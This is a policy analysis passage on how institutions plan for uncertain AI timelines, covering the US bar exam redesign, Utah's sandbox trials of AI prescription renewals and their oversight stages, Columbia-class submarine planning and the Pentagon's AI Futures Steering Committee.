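Students who started law school in August 2026 will normally take the bar exam in July 2029. If AI automates most entry-level legal work before the rollout ends in July 2028, the exam will test them on many tasks that few employers would pay a beginner to do. If NCBE decided this month to add a full subject on AI and gave as much notice as it did for family law, the subject would first appear on the February 2032 exam.

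Supervised practice would become harder to provide on the same timeline. A report from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) warns that AI, fewer contested hearings and less mentoring already give new lawyers fewer chances to build skills. If firms stopped hiring juniors, a state that relied entirely on Oregon's approach would have to train its candidates in law-school clinics or publicly funded placements instead, and these take time to arrange.

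A new exam also does nothing for the country's roughly 1.3 million lawyers who already hold a licence. Courts could reach them sooner by requiring training in how to check AI's work, or by setting rules on who is responsible for an AI-drafted filing. A licence would still help identify that person, unless courts let AI systems practise on their own, as Utah is trying with medical prescriptions.

On a long timeline, the exam could slowly become outdated. If NextGen lasts 15 years, candidates in 2041 will take a test based on a survey from 2019. Most of its subjects would probably still be relevant, as broad knowledge tends to be in a school curriculum, but the exam could badly misjudge how much weight to give drafting, checking and advising.

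Starting another complete redesign now would be a poor response to either timeline. At the pace of the last one, it would reach candidates in 2035, which would be too late if the transformation came early, and it might be based on how lawyers worked in 2028. NCBE would do better to add one task in which candidates check AI output using supplied materials, and to announce the date of its next survey. If AI turned out to matter less than expected, NCBE could remove the task in the next blueprint.

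## Utah's trials of AI prescribing: small, reversible permissions

Rewriting a licensing exam takes years, but a state can change the rules for one company much sooner. Utah has done this with prescriptions, which normally only licensed professionals may authorise. Since the start of 2026 it has let an AI system from the company Doctronic handle some prescription renewals, at first with a doctor approving each one. In October the state approved a pilot in which AI can issue a patient's first prescription for acne.

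### A waiver for one company

Utah runs a *regulatory sandbox*, in which regulators waive certain rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product under supervision. The legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in May 2024 to manage it. The Office needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the field before it can grant a waiver, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes earlier agreements that covered a mental health app for teenagers and software that helps dentists with diagnosis.

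The terms for Doctronic appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The AI remains unlicensed, but the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce certain rules, including those against unlicensed practice, as long as the system only renews prescriptions and the company keeps to the agreement. Doctors whose names appear on the AI's renewals get similar protection, but patients keep their right to sue.

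Federal law doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks an electronic prescription network for anything more recent. It then asks what the medicine is for and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, a doctor takes over. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

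The agreement lists 192 medicines, from vitamin D and ibuprofen to antidepressants, contraceptives and the blood thinner apixaban. It excludes controlled substances, and the AI can't start or change a treatment.

Human review loosens in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | When a doctor checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the AI has acted |
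| 3 | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the first stage as 250 renewals for each class of drug, but the signed agreement limits it to 250 patients in total. Spread evenly over the nine listed classes, that would be about 28 patients per class and little more than one per medicine.

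Each month Doctronic must report how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and any complaints or harm. Either the company or the Office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The waiver also lapses if Doctronic breaks the terms and can't offer an acceptable plan to fix the problem. But the agreement sets no pass mark for any of its performance measures, so no particular error rate obliges the state to stop.

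### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, that strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The board also complained about how late it had learned of the agreement. It dated the agreement to 6 January, but that was when the state announced it, more than two months after the parties had signed. *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, an article by the health law firm Hooper Lundy, reports that the board argued it was best placed to judge such a programme.

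The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Its main reason was that the pilot was still in stage 1, so a doctor checked every renewal before it went out. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. It criticised the board for acting outside a public meeting but invited members to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

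That reply deals with the immediate danger but not with the later stages, because it relies on a check before every renewal, which those stages don't have. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) made this point in May, warning that human review would become episodic instead of continuous. The board also had a fair complaint about procedure. The agreement promised it the benchmark results, but its doctors would have been more useful earlier, when the state was deciding which results to ask for.

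### What the early results can support

When the pilot launched, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. The figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, where the system's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study, which did not test prescription renewals.

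After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where doctors and the AI disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as no higher than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to abuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

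The update does not include the number of patients these findings cover. The pilot was still in stage 1, so there were at most 250 if the agreement's cap applied, which is too few to rule out uncommon errors. If a system makes no serious errors in *n* patients, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because a system with that rate would have roughly a 5% chance of getting through *n* patients without one. This upper bound is 1.2% for 250 patients and 0.24% for the 1,250 patients in the first two stages.

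Even those limits depend on the reviewing doctors noticing every error. A doctor who approves hundreds of AI renewals could come to rely on the software too much, as some specialists in the mammography trial seem to have done. The risk of a lawsuit may also push doctors to agree with the AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a study in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient suing the radiologist was 56% when no AI was involved and 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed. A doctor who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong may therefore fare worse in court. A high agreement rate would be more convincing if the doctors had made their own decisions before seeing the AI's.

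### The October 2026 expansion

Utah had already approved a second company, Legion Health, to test renewals, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. In October the state added three pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists them as first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three could eventually operate without human review.

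Nolla Health's year-long acne pilot covers only treatments applied to the skin, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). The medicines are milder than many on Doctronic's list, but the AI's task is harder because no doctor has already examined the patient and chosen a treatment.

News reports conflict on how much doctors are involved. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reported that doctors must review every case, while Vohnoutka's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) described prescribing without a doctor's visit. These are partly different claims, since a doctor can approve a prescription without meeting the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires Nolla to follow the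 oversight methods in its own proposal, which Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) described as three stages of physician review.

*Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors* (Responsibility2nd, 2026), a news summary reposted on a discussion forum, gives more detail but is a weaker source. By its account, two physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, and doctors then move to weekly reviews of prescriptions already issued. It also reports Nolla's claim that clinicians agree with its system in more than 96% of cases, but gives no sample size.

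Within a year of its agreement with Doctronic, the state wrote a better one with Nolla for acne prescribing. Doctronic's 12 months began when the parties signed, so some of the time passed before any patient used the system, and almost half had gone by April with the pilot still in stage 1. Nolla's 12 months begin when customers can use the product. Nolla must also share data with outside auditors whom the Office has vetted, and its terms of service can't disclaim liability for medical harm.

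### The pilot as an option

Like training specialists in two stages, a pilot lets the state put off a larger decision by accepting a small burden now. Officials and reviewing doctors spend time on it, and from stage 2 onwards patients also bear some risk. Suppose that one renewal in 200 contained a serious mistake. A careful doctor should catch these in stage 1, but in stage 2 about five of the 1,000 patients would have a wrong renewal before a doctor looked at it. The agreement sets no limit on the number of patients in stage 3, so more patients would be at risk as more people used the system.

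In return, the state could learn which medicines cause problems, how many requests still need a doctor, and whether patients miss fewer doses. It could then expand or shorten the list of medicines, keep doctors' checks in place for longer, or stop the trial. Stopping would cause fairly little disruption, because the AI renews only what another clinician has prescribed, and a patient who had just renewed could have up to 90 days to find a doctor. A permanent change to the licensing laws would be much harder to reverse. If the state refused to run any trial, it would learn nothing about how patients use such a system.

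### Whether the trials can answer the question

A trial is worth running only if its results could change what the state does next. The table compares the Doctronic pilot with a stronger design.

| Feature | A strong trial | The Doctronic pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Similar patients who renew in the usual way | None; doctors review the AI's own decisions |
| Error rates agreed beforehand | A number that requires a pause | Named measures without numbers |
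| Independent evaluation | Outsiders choose and judge the cases | Mostly the company's own reports and reviewers |
| End date | A fixed date, with results due before any extension | 12 months, with one extension of up to 12 more |

A comparison group matters because ordinary renewals are far from perfect. Doctronic's proposal points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the AI should need access to a patient's full health record, and compared the AI's position with the information clinicians routinely have. Utah could compare the AI with the usual process by assigning eligible requests to one or the other at random. Detecting a fall in serious problems from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 patients in each group, far more than the first two stages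 provide.

Setting an error rate in advance would be easier. For example, the state could pause the pilot at the third serious error among the first 250 patients. A system that made serious errors in 2% of cases would have about an 88% chance of triggering the pause, while one at 0.2% would have about a 1% chance. Officials might choose a different number, but they should choose it before they know the results.

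Small samples in stage 3 would also be slow to reveal rare mistakes. If the AI handled 1,000 renewals a month and made one serious error per 1,000, a 5% sample would include an error about once every 20 months. Pharmacists and patients might expose errors sooner, but only if they recognised and reported them.

Independent evaluation is improving. Utah announced outside evaluators along with the October pilots, Stevens reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health have signed contracts to test tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

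The timing of Doctronic's final report makes the end date less useful. The Office has to decide on an extension before the first 12 months are up, but the report isn't due until 30 days after the agreement ends. When they decide, officials would have the monthly reports but not the company's full account of harm, complaints and legal action.

### Permanent by default, or unprepared

A pilot that nobody stops can gradually become normal practice. The sandbox law was due to expire in May 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027, according to Mondaq's *Utah enacts AI amendments targeted at mental health chatbots and generative AI*. Doctronic's first 12 months ended in October 2026, but Nonalgorithmic described the pilot as still running on 1 December, which suggests that the state has extended it. Slides on medical regulation on the State of Utah's website list the unclear boundary between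 pilots, deployment and experimentation as a gap in the rules.

A draft law that the Office published on 24 November would draw that boundary more firmly. Nonalgorithmic explains that an AI system that acts before a clinician has reviewed its output could operate only under a temporary sandbox agreement. Checking only a sample of outputs, or checking them after they reach the patient, would not count as meaningful review, so the restriction would cover Doctronic's second and third stages. The draft would stop such systems from becoming permanent by default, but it would also leave those that prove safe with no route to permanent approval.

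The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill, would instead create a permanent framework for AI clinical services and require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts them. The institute wants to prevent doctors from blocking competition, which is a reasonable concern. But a state that made it harder to tighten the rules would lose much of the benefit of a reversible trial.

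Refusing to experiment also has drawbacks. Doctronic's proposal cites a report that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and patients who can't get an appointment may go without medicine. Preparation also takes time. Utah set up its Office in May 2024 and could pass a law based on the first pilots in its 2027 session, almost three years later. A state that started now and moved at the same pace would have its law in late 2029. If timelines are short, it would be writing rules for far more capable systems with hardly any experience of supervising them. Even if timelines turn out to be long, the state would have lost little by running a small trial.

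But evidence about a particular AI system goes out of date quickly. Doctronic proposes to keep improving its system, and the agreement does not require the pilot to return to stage 1 after a major change. Results from the first 250 patients might therefore apply to a version that nobody uses any more. Experience with reporting, auditing and liability should stay useful for longer. Utah's draft law would at least make hospitals record which version of each tool they are running.

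### How licensing bodies affect the speed of deployment

When AI arrives in a licensed field depends partly on the licensing body's own decisions. A system good enough to renew prescriptions can't do so on its own until someone changes or waives the rules, and each waiver brings deployment forward. Hooper Lundy lists Arizona, Delaware and Texas among the other states with active sandboxes, so Utah's results could affect decisions elsewhere. Payment also matters, and according to Nonalgorithmic, a draft US Senate bill would have Medicare test payments for AI systems that do clinical work independently.

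Regulators don't control the whole process. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, thinks the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). But for autonomous systems, regulation can contribute to that lack of proof, because a company can't show how its product performs in ordinary practice if the rules keep it out.

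This makes deployment a misleading signpost for a licensing body. If a medical board decided to act once a tenth of renewals went through AI, its own ban could keep the figure at zero however good the technology became. The board would do better to track how well AI performs too, which it could do without waiving any rules. A clinic could run an AI system in the background on real requests while doctors made every decision without seeing the AI's answers. The board could then see how often the system would have been wrong, and repeat the test each year with newer versions. Such a test can't show whether patients would use the service or take their medicine more regularly, but it would expose them to almost no clinical risk.

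## Submarines, aircraft and the Pentagon's committee on future AI

Utah can end its prescribing trials at any time and for any reason. The US Navy has much less freedom with its twelve Columbia-class submarines. Design work began in 2011, and the submarines will carry nuclear missiles into the 2080s.

### A submarine planned to the 2080s

A missile submarine deters an attack by staying hidden. An enemy that destroyed every American airfield and missile silo would still face retaliation from boats it couldn't find. The Columbia class replaces fourteen Ohio-class submarines, the oldest of which date from the 1980s. The dates below come from Navy plans, contracts and reviews, including a 2024 review that found the first boat 12 to 16 months late.

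| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2011 | The Pentagon approves the start of design work |
| November 2020 | The Navy signs the main construction contract for the first boat |
| October 2027 | Original delivery date for the first boat |
| Late 2028 or early 2029 | Delivery date after the 2024 review |
| About 2031 | First patrol |
| 2035 | Order for the twelfth boat |
| Early 2040s | The twelfth boat enters service |
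| 2080s | The last boats retire |

In 2024 the Navy estimated that the twelve boats would cost about $126 billion. Each should serve for 42 years on a single load of reactor fuel. This avoids a long and expensive refuelling halfway through, but it also removes a chance to reconsider whether to keep the boat. In the 1990s the Navy retired several attack submarines early because it didn't want to pay to refuel them.

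Ord's median date for transformative AI, 2038, falls before the twelfth boat enters service. The Navy can't put off replacing the Ohio boats until it knows whether Ord is right, because they are wearing out. It has planned to gain a little time by keeping up to five of them in service for a few extra years. It also orders the new boats one by one, with the first in the 2021 budget, the second in 2024 and one a year from 2026 to 2035, so Congress could in principle stop early, though it would already have paid for the design and the shipyards.

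### Aircraft on a shorter cycle

The US Air Force is buying some aircraft much faster. Its *collaborative combat aircraft* are uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters, carrying extra missiles or sensors. The Air Force chose two companies to build prototypes in April 2024, and both designs had flown by the end of October 2025. It hoped each aircraft would cost a quarter to a third as much as an F-35, the main American crewed fighter, so that it could accept losing some in combat. It also buys the aircraft and the software that flies their missions separately, so it can replace one without the other.

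A short cycle lets the Air Force buy a small batch of aircraft, learn from it and change the next one. If AI pilots improved quickly, it could buy more uncrewed jets. If they disappointed, it would be left with a few hundred cheap aircraft instead of a fleet it had to keep for forty years.

These jets are designed to accompany crewed fighters, so they don't free the Air Force from its longer commitments. The Pentagon plans to fly the F-35 into the 2080s. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposes $11.1 billion for buying, modifying and sustaining F-35s, plus $2.9 billion for further development. No cheap drone can yet do a missile submarine's job either. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to authorise more than $1 billion extra for uncrewed vessels, but these would be an addition to the fleet.

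### Replacing the parts of a long-lived hull

Even if the hull has to last for decades, the Navy can make its contents easier to change. A *modular open system* divides a ship or aircraft into parts that connect through published standards, much as a computer accepts any keyboard with the right plug. Engineers can replace one part without redesigning the rest, and because the standards are published, a different company can supply the replacement. Since 2019, American law has required major new weapons programmes to take this approach as far as practicable.

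The best evidence that it works comes from submarines. In the 1990s American submarines were losing their advantage in sonar, the equipment that detects other vessels by sound. The Navy replaced purpose-built sonar computers with commercial processors and began updating the software roughly every two years and the hardware roughly every four. At that pace, a Columbia-class submarine would receive about twenty generations of software and ten of hardware before it retired.

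The Navy had less success with the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship designed to switch within days between equipment for hunting mines, submarines and small boats. The equipment arrived years late, and crews needed different training for each job. In 2016 the Navy gave up routine swapping and assigned each ship a single role. It later cancelled the submarine-hunting equipment and retired some ships after only a few years of service. The ship depended on new equipment that didn't yet work, whereas the sonar programme had improved a job that crews already did.

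Wider evidence is limited. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a review of 20 weapons programmes in January 2025. Fourteen reported using a modular open approach to at least some extent, while others cited the extra design time and cost as barriers. The programmes had not formally compared the costs with the benefits, so the Pentagon couldn't tell for which of them the approach had been worthwhile.

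Contracts matter as much as engineering, because if the original builder owns the technical details of a connection, the Navy can't easily invite a rival to supply a better part. The Senate's draft defence act for 2027 would make contractors justify restrictions on technical data, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Even with full access to the data, the Navy could upgrade only what it had left room for. A new computer needs space, electricity and cooling, and nobody can replace the hull, the reactor or the sixteen missile tubes.

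### How assumption-based planning works

To decide which parts of a plan most need protection, planners can start with what has to be true for the plan to succeed. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed *assumption-based planning* for the US Army in the late 1980s and published a full description in 1993. It starts from an existing plan, so it suits an organisation that has already committed itself. Planners take five steps:

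1. They list the plan's assumptions. Many are unstated, so Dewar suggests looking for sentences that say something "will" or "must" happen.
2. They pick out the assumptions that are both *load-bearing* and *vulnerable*. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a major change in the plan. It is vulnerable if something plausible could make it fail within the plan's lifetime.
3. They choose signposts that would show an assumption becoming more vulnerable.
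4. They take *shaping actions*, which make the assumption less likely to fail.
5. They take *hedging actions*, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

Planners carry out shaping and hedging actions without waiting for a signpost. They don't need to agree on when AI will arrive, only that it could plausibly break the assumption before the plan ends. For a plan that runs to the 2080s, almost every serious AI timeline allows for that.

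### Two assumptions behind the submarine

The first critical assumption is that submarines will stay hard to find. AI could make them easier to find by detecting fainter sounds amid the noise of the sea, or by combining weak signals from many kinds of sensor.

A simple calculation shows why better processing could matter so much. If one sensor can detect a submarine within *r* kilometres, the number needed to cover an area *A* is roughly:

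*N* = *A* / (π*r*²)

If the submarines patrol 10 million square kilometres of ocean, a rival would need about 32,000 sensors with a range of 10 kilometres to cover it. If AI doubled the range to 20 kilometres, the rival would need about 8,000, a quarter as many, because the area each sensor covers grows with the square of its range.

A group at the Australian National University concluded in 2020 that the oceans were likely to become "transparent" by the 2050s, when every Columbia-class boat should be in service. But that was a structured judgement about many uncertain technologies. A rival would have to place thousands of sensors, power them and get their data back from the deep ocean. It would also have to follow all the boats at once and have weapons close enough to attack them. The Navy could also use AI to plan quieter routes or operate decoys. The assumption that the boats can stay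 hidden is clearly vulnerable over sixty years, but there is little evidence about when it might fail.

The second assumption is that the boats' computers and communications will stay secure. A crew has to trust that an order to launch is genuine, and the missiles have to work when needed. AI could help attackers find software flaws faster than the Navy fixes them. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, warned that AI could speed up intrusions like those of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that got into American phone networks.

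The table suggests how the Navy might respond. It may already do some of this in secret.

| | Submarines stay hard to find | Computers and communications stay secure |
|---|---|---|
| Signpost | The Navy's own hunters find its boats more often in exercises | Friendly testers using AI break into a copy of the boat's systems |
| Shaping action | Make the boats quieter; develop decoys; seek limits on tracking missile submarines | Use AI to find and fix flaws first; keep critical systems separate |
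| Hedging action | Keep bombers and land-based missiles; review the number of boats before each order | Keep simple backup equipment; leave room for replacement computers |

Modular design helps far more with the second assumption than with the first. The Navy can replace a vulnerable computer, but if rivals could track any large object in the ocean, no new component would hide a submarine 170 metres long. In that case, the main hedge has to be outside the submarine programme. The contents list of the U.S. Senate's draft defence act, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), includes a ban on reducing the number of land-based intercontinental missiles. Such a ban would preserve those missiles as a hedge, whatever its supporters' reasons.

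The first signpost is the harder one to use. A rival that learned to find submarines would probably keep it secret, so the Navy has to rely on experiments against its own boats. If those experiments showed that the boats could be found, a new class of submarine would still take 15 to 20 years by the earlier estimate, and the Navy would have to depend on its hedges for most of that time.

The method doesn't measure how much a hedge is worth, so planners would need something like robust decision making for that. It also relies on people inside an organisation to question assumptions their careers may depend on. A submarine officer might well hesitate to write that submarines could become obsolete, which is a reason to give the task to someone more senior than the people running the programme.

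### The AI Futures Steering Committee

In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee with the necessary seniority, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The order is in section 1535 of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets American defence policy. The idea had come before Congress earlier as the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee".

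U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) gives the committee two co-chairs. One is the Pentagon's deputy secretary, and the other is the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces. The members include the deputy heads of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard. They also include the officials responsible for acquisition, research, intelligence, the budget and AI.

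The committee has six tasks:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists today, up to and including AGI;
- analyse forecasts of the technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons;
- assess how adversaries might develop and use AI;
- analyse what advanced AI would do to the Pentagon's own systems, doctrine, training and resources;
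- develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, with limits on misuse, ways for people to override it, and measurable goals for budgeting;
- study the threat from adversaries' advanced AI and develop defences against it.

The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, and the committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary has to report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's legal basis ends on 31 December 2027.

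Two omissions in the law could weaken the committee's work. The law doesn't define AGI, so members could agree on a forecast while imagining quite different events. It also doesn't require them to re-examine weapons the Pentagon is already buying. The third and sixth tasks would cover a rival's use of AI to find submarines, but the committee doesn't have to say what that would mean for the Columbia class.

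The committee also has no dedicated staff or budget. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) points out that its members are already busy and may be tempted to send subordinates with less authority. Those subordinates could produce a report that meets the legal requirement but postpones the difficult disagreements. Depending on when the committee first met, it might have only three or four meetings before the report is due.

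### Whether the committee has met

Nobody outside the Pentagon seems to know whether the committee has been formed or has met. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of either by 30 June 2026, and no record of a meeting seems to have appeared since. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either event, so this is weak evidence of inaction. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the plans within 60 days. The report due in January should settle the question if it is delivered.

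At the May hearing, Senator Joni Ernst warned that without support from leaders, a new biotechnology office that Congress had ordered was "just an organizational chart entry". Michael replied that the office had a leader who reported directly to the deputy secretary, and a draft charter that the Pentagon had shared with Congress. Congress could ask for the same evidence about the AI committee.

The 2027 defence act gives Congress a chance to extend or strengthen the committee. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the Senate version lists AI measures including a legal review process for autonomous weapons, the widespread use of AI agents, and a study of whether AI is eroding essential military skills, but it doesn't mention the steering committee.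 The Senate bill would, though, extend two other temporary bodies, commissions on the Afghanistan war and the National Defense Strategy.

Representative Pat Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a more lasting arrangement, an AGI Preparedness Initiative with no end date. The initiative would define levels of AGI, run war games on how advanced AI could endanger existing military plans, and report to Congress every year. At least half of its technical staff would need graduate training or equivalent experience in AI or a related field. Within a year, the Pentagon would also need a plan for using the findings in its operational planning. This proposal is much closer to assumption-based planning than section 1535 is, though it focuses on operational plans and includes little about what to buy.

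### A strategy that puts speed first

The committee's cautious mandate sits beside a very different instruction. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued a strategy for "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Basumallik and colleagues quote its phrase "speed wins" and its judgement that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its users intend.)

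Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would treat barriers to AI, including those in testing and contracting, as operational risks. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, a special team can waive any requirement that isn't set by law.

The case for speed is reasonable. Senator Elissa Slotkin told the May hearing that China was about 6 to 12 months behind in AI, so a two-year approval process could use up the whole American lead. Software is also the part of the armed forces that can change quickly. Michael said that 1.4 million of the department's 3 million people had used its AI tools within a few months of a new platform's launch, up from 80,000. If one of these tools works poorly, the department can withdraw it.

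But the strategy shortens lead times without making ships or aircraft easier to replace. It could even make modular upgrades riskier, because each new version of a submarine's software is another chance to introduce a serious fault. Every version therefore needs testing. Faster testing would help a great deal, but skipping tests would undermine the reason for making the software replaceable.

GAO's latest findings suggest that oversight has not kept up. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines the department's "Responsible AI" programme, which is meant to make AI trustworthy enough for troops to adopt it quickly. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office running the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By then the department had 378 reported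 uses of AI.

The programme's coordinating council also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials had other priorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's account of the GAO report. Officials from four parts of the department said that during the gap they ran into problems the council could have helped with. The council still had no charter when GAO reported. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staffing needs.

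These posts deal with the AI that the department uses today, so filling them wouldn't help the Navy decide whether to buy another submarine. The council's lapse is more relevant because it shows that a Pentagon committee on AI can stop meeting for months when its members are busy. The steering committee's members are considerably busier, though Section 1535 does at least require the committee to meet quarterly.

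### Can a temporary committee change a thirty-year purchase?

The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, one day before the president's budget request for 2028, so it will come too late to shape that request. The first budget the report could influence is the one for 2029, which the Pentagon will prepare during 2027 and should send to Congress in February 2028, by which time the committee will no longer exist.

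If the Navy keeps to its schedule, five Columbia-class boats will be in the budget by 2028, leaving seven to order. In theory, the committee could therefore affect more than half the class. But the Navy buys some parts years ahead, and cancelling later boats would leave fewer missiles at sea without making the earlier boats harder to find. Serious doubt about whether the boats can stay hidden would justify spending on hedges long before it justified stopping construction.

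The committee's great advantage is that its members largely control the budget. The deputy secretary oversees it, the comptroller assembles it, and the deputy heads of the services help decide what their services request. If they agreed in the summer of 2027 to reserve more power and cooling for future computers, or to pay for yearly experiments in finding American submarines, they could put the money in the 2029 request themselves. Harrigan's initiative would have expert staff and a permanent mandate, but its leader would be the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who doesn't decide how many ships to build. Since August 2025 that officer hasn't even reported directly to the deputy secretary.

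Basumallik and colleagues think the eleven months between the report and the committee's end could matter more than the report itself. The members would best use that time by giving a permanent office a task that continues after the committee ends. For example, they could require every programme expected to be in service beyond 2040 to list the assumptions that AI might break, with a signpost and a hedge for each, and to update the list with every budget request. The acquisition office could enforce this without a new law.

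Congress could make the requirement harder to drop. The Senate bill already includes an "analysis of force requirements for alternative warfighting scenarios", and legislators could ask for scenarios in which AI arrives early, arrives late or falls short of expectations. The same bill would allow the Pentagon to create a permanent command for robotic and autonomous systems. That command would have a strong interest in arguing for uncrewed vessels, as submarine officers do in defending submarines, so the review would need someone independent of both.

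## Which commitments hold up on short and long timelines

Institutions as different as a navy ordering submarines and an exam board need to know how long a decision takes to carry out, how hard it is to undo and what might warn them in time. The seven decisions differ widely on all three.

| Decision | Lead time | Commitment period | Reversibility | Signals | Who pays for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
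| Thames Barrier | About 30 years, including approval | Many decades | Open until 2040, then very costly to change | Good: tide gauges measure the sea directly | People living and working behind the defences |
| Air-launched weapons | Several years of buying | Until the weapons are used or expire | Partial: each restocking can change the mix | Poor: the next war may be unlike the last | Aircrews and the forces they support |
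| Radiology training | 9 years or more | A career of 30 years or more | High for a smaller class, low for a closed programme | Early ones mislead; accurate ones come late | Patients, and trainees with debts |
| England's curriculum | Just over 4 years | About 14 years last time | Low for statutory content, high for lesson materials | None in time for children already at school | Pupils, mostly as adults |
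| American bar exam | 8½ years | 10–20 years | Low for whole subjects, higher for single tasks | Surveys show how lawyers work now, not later | Candidates and their clients |
| Utah's AI prescribing | 17 months to the first agreement | 12 months, with one extension | High: either side can stop at any time | The trial produces its own, from few patients | Patients |
| Columbia-class submarines | About 20 years | 42 years for each boat | Low for the hull and reactor, high for computers | Poor: a rival would hide a breakthrough | The whole country, including future taxpayers |

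The Thames planners have by far the best signal, so they can safely leave their choice of barrier until 2040. AI offers no comparable signal, and institutions that depend on its social effects are the worst off. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that technical capabilities are easier to predict than social impacts, and calls the effects of even today's AI three to five years from now "anyone's guess". A school would have to predict 13 years ahead to know what its youngest pupils will need when they leave.

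Utah makes up for weak signals by running trials, which work when a decision divides into small pieces. An exam board can try one new task on a few hundred candidates, and an air force can buy a small batch of uncrewed jets. A navy can't divide a submarine purchase this way. It can test a new computer or a quieter pump, but not a 42-year commitment, so its protection against a wrong guess has to come largely from other weapons.

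In most of these cases, the people whom a mistake would harm don't make the decision. An education minister who chose badly in 2027 would probably have left office long before anyone could tell, and the pupils are too young to vote. Utah's patients are somewhat better protected because they can sue and the company can lose its waiver.

### Policies that depend on a date

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on AI timelines. Some should be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or if it comes from methods quite unlike today's. For governments, they list technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends, and forums for international coordination. These investments remain useful because they build general abilities and don't depend on one technical design.

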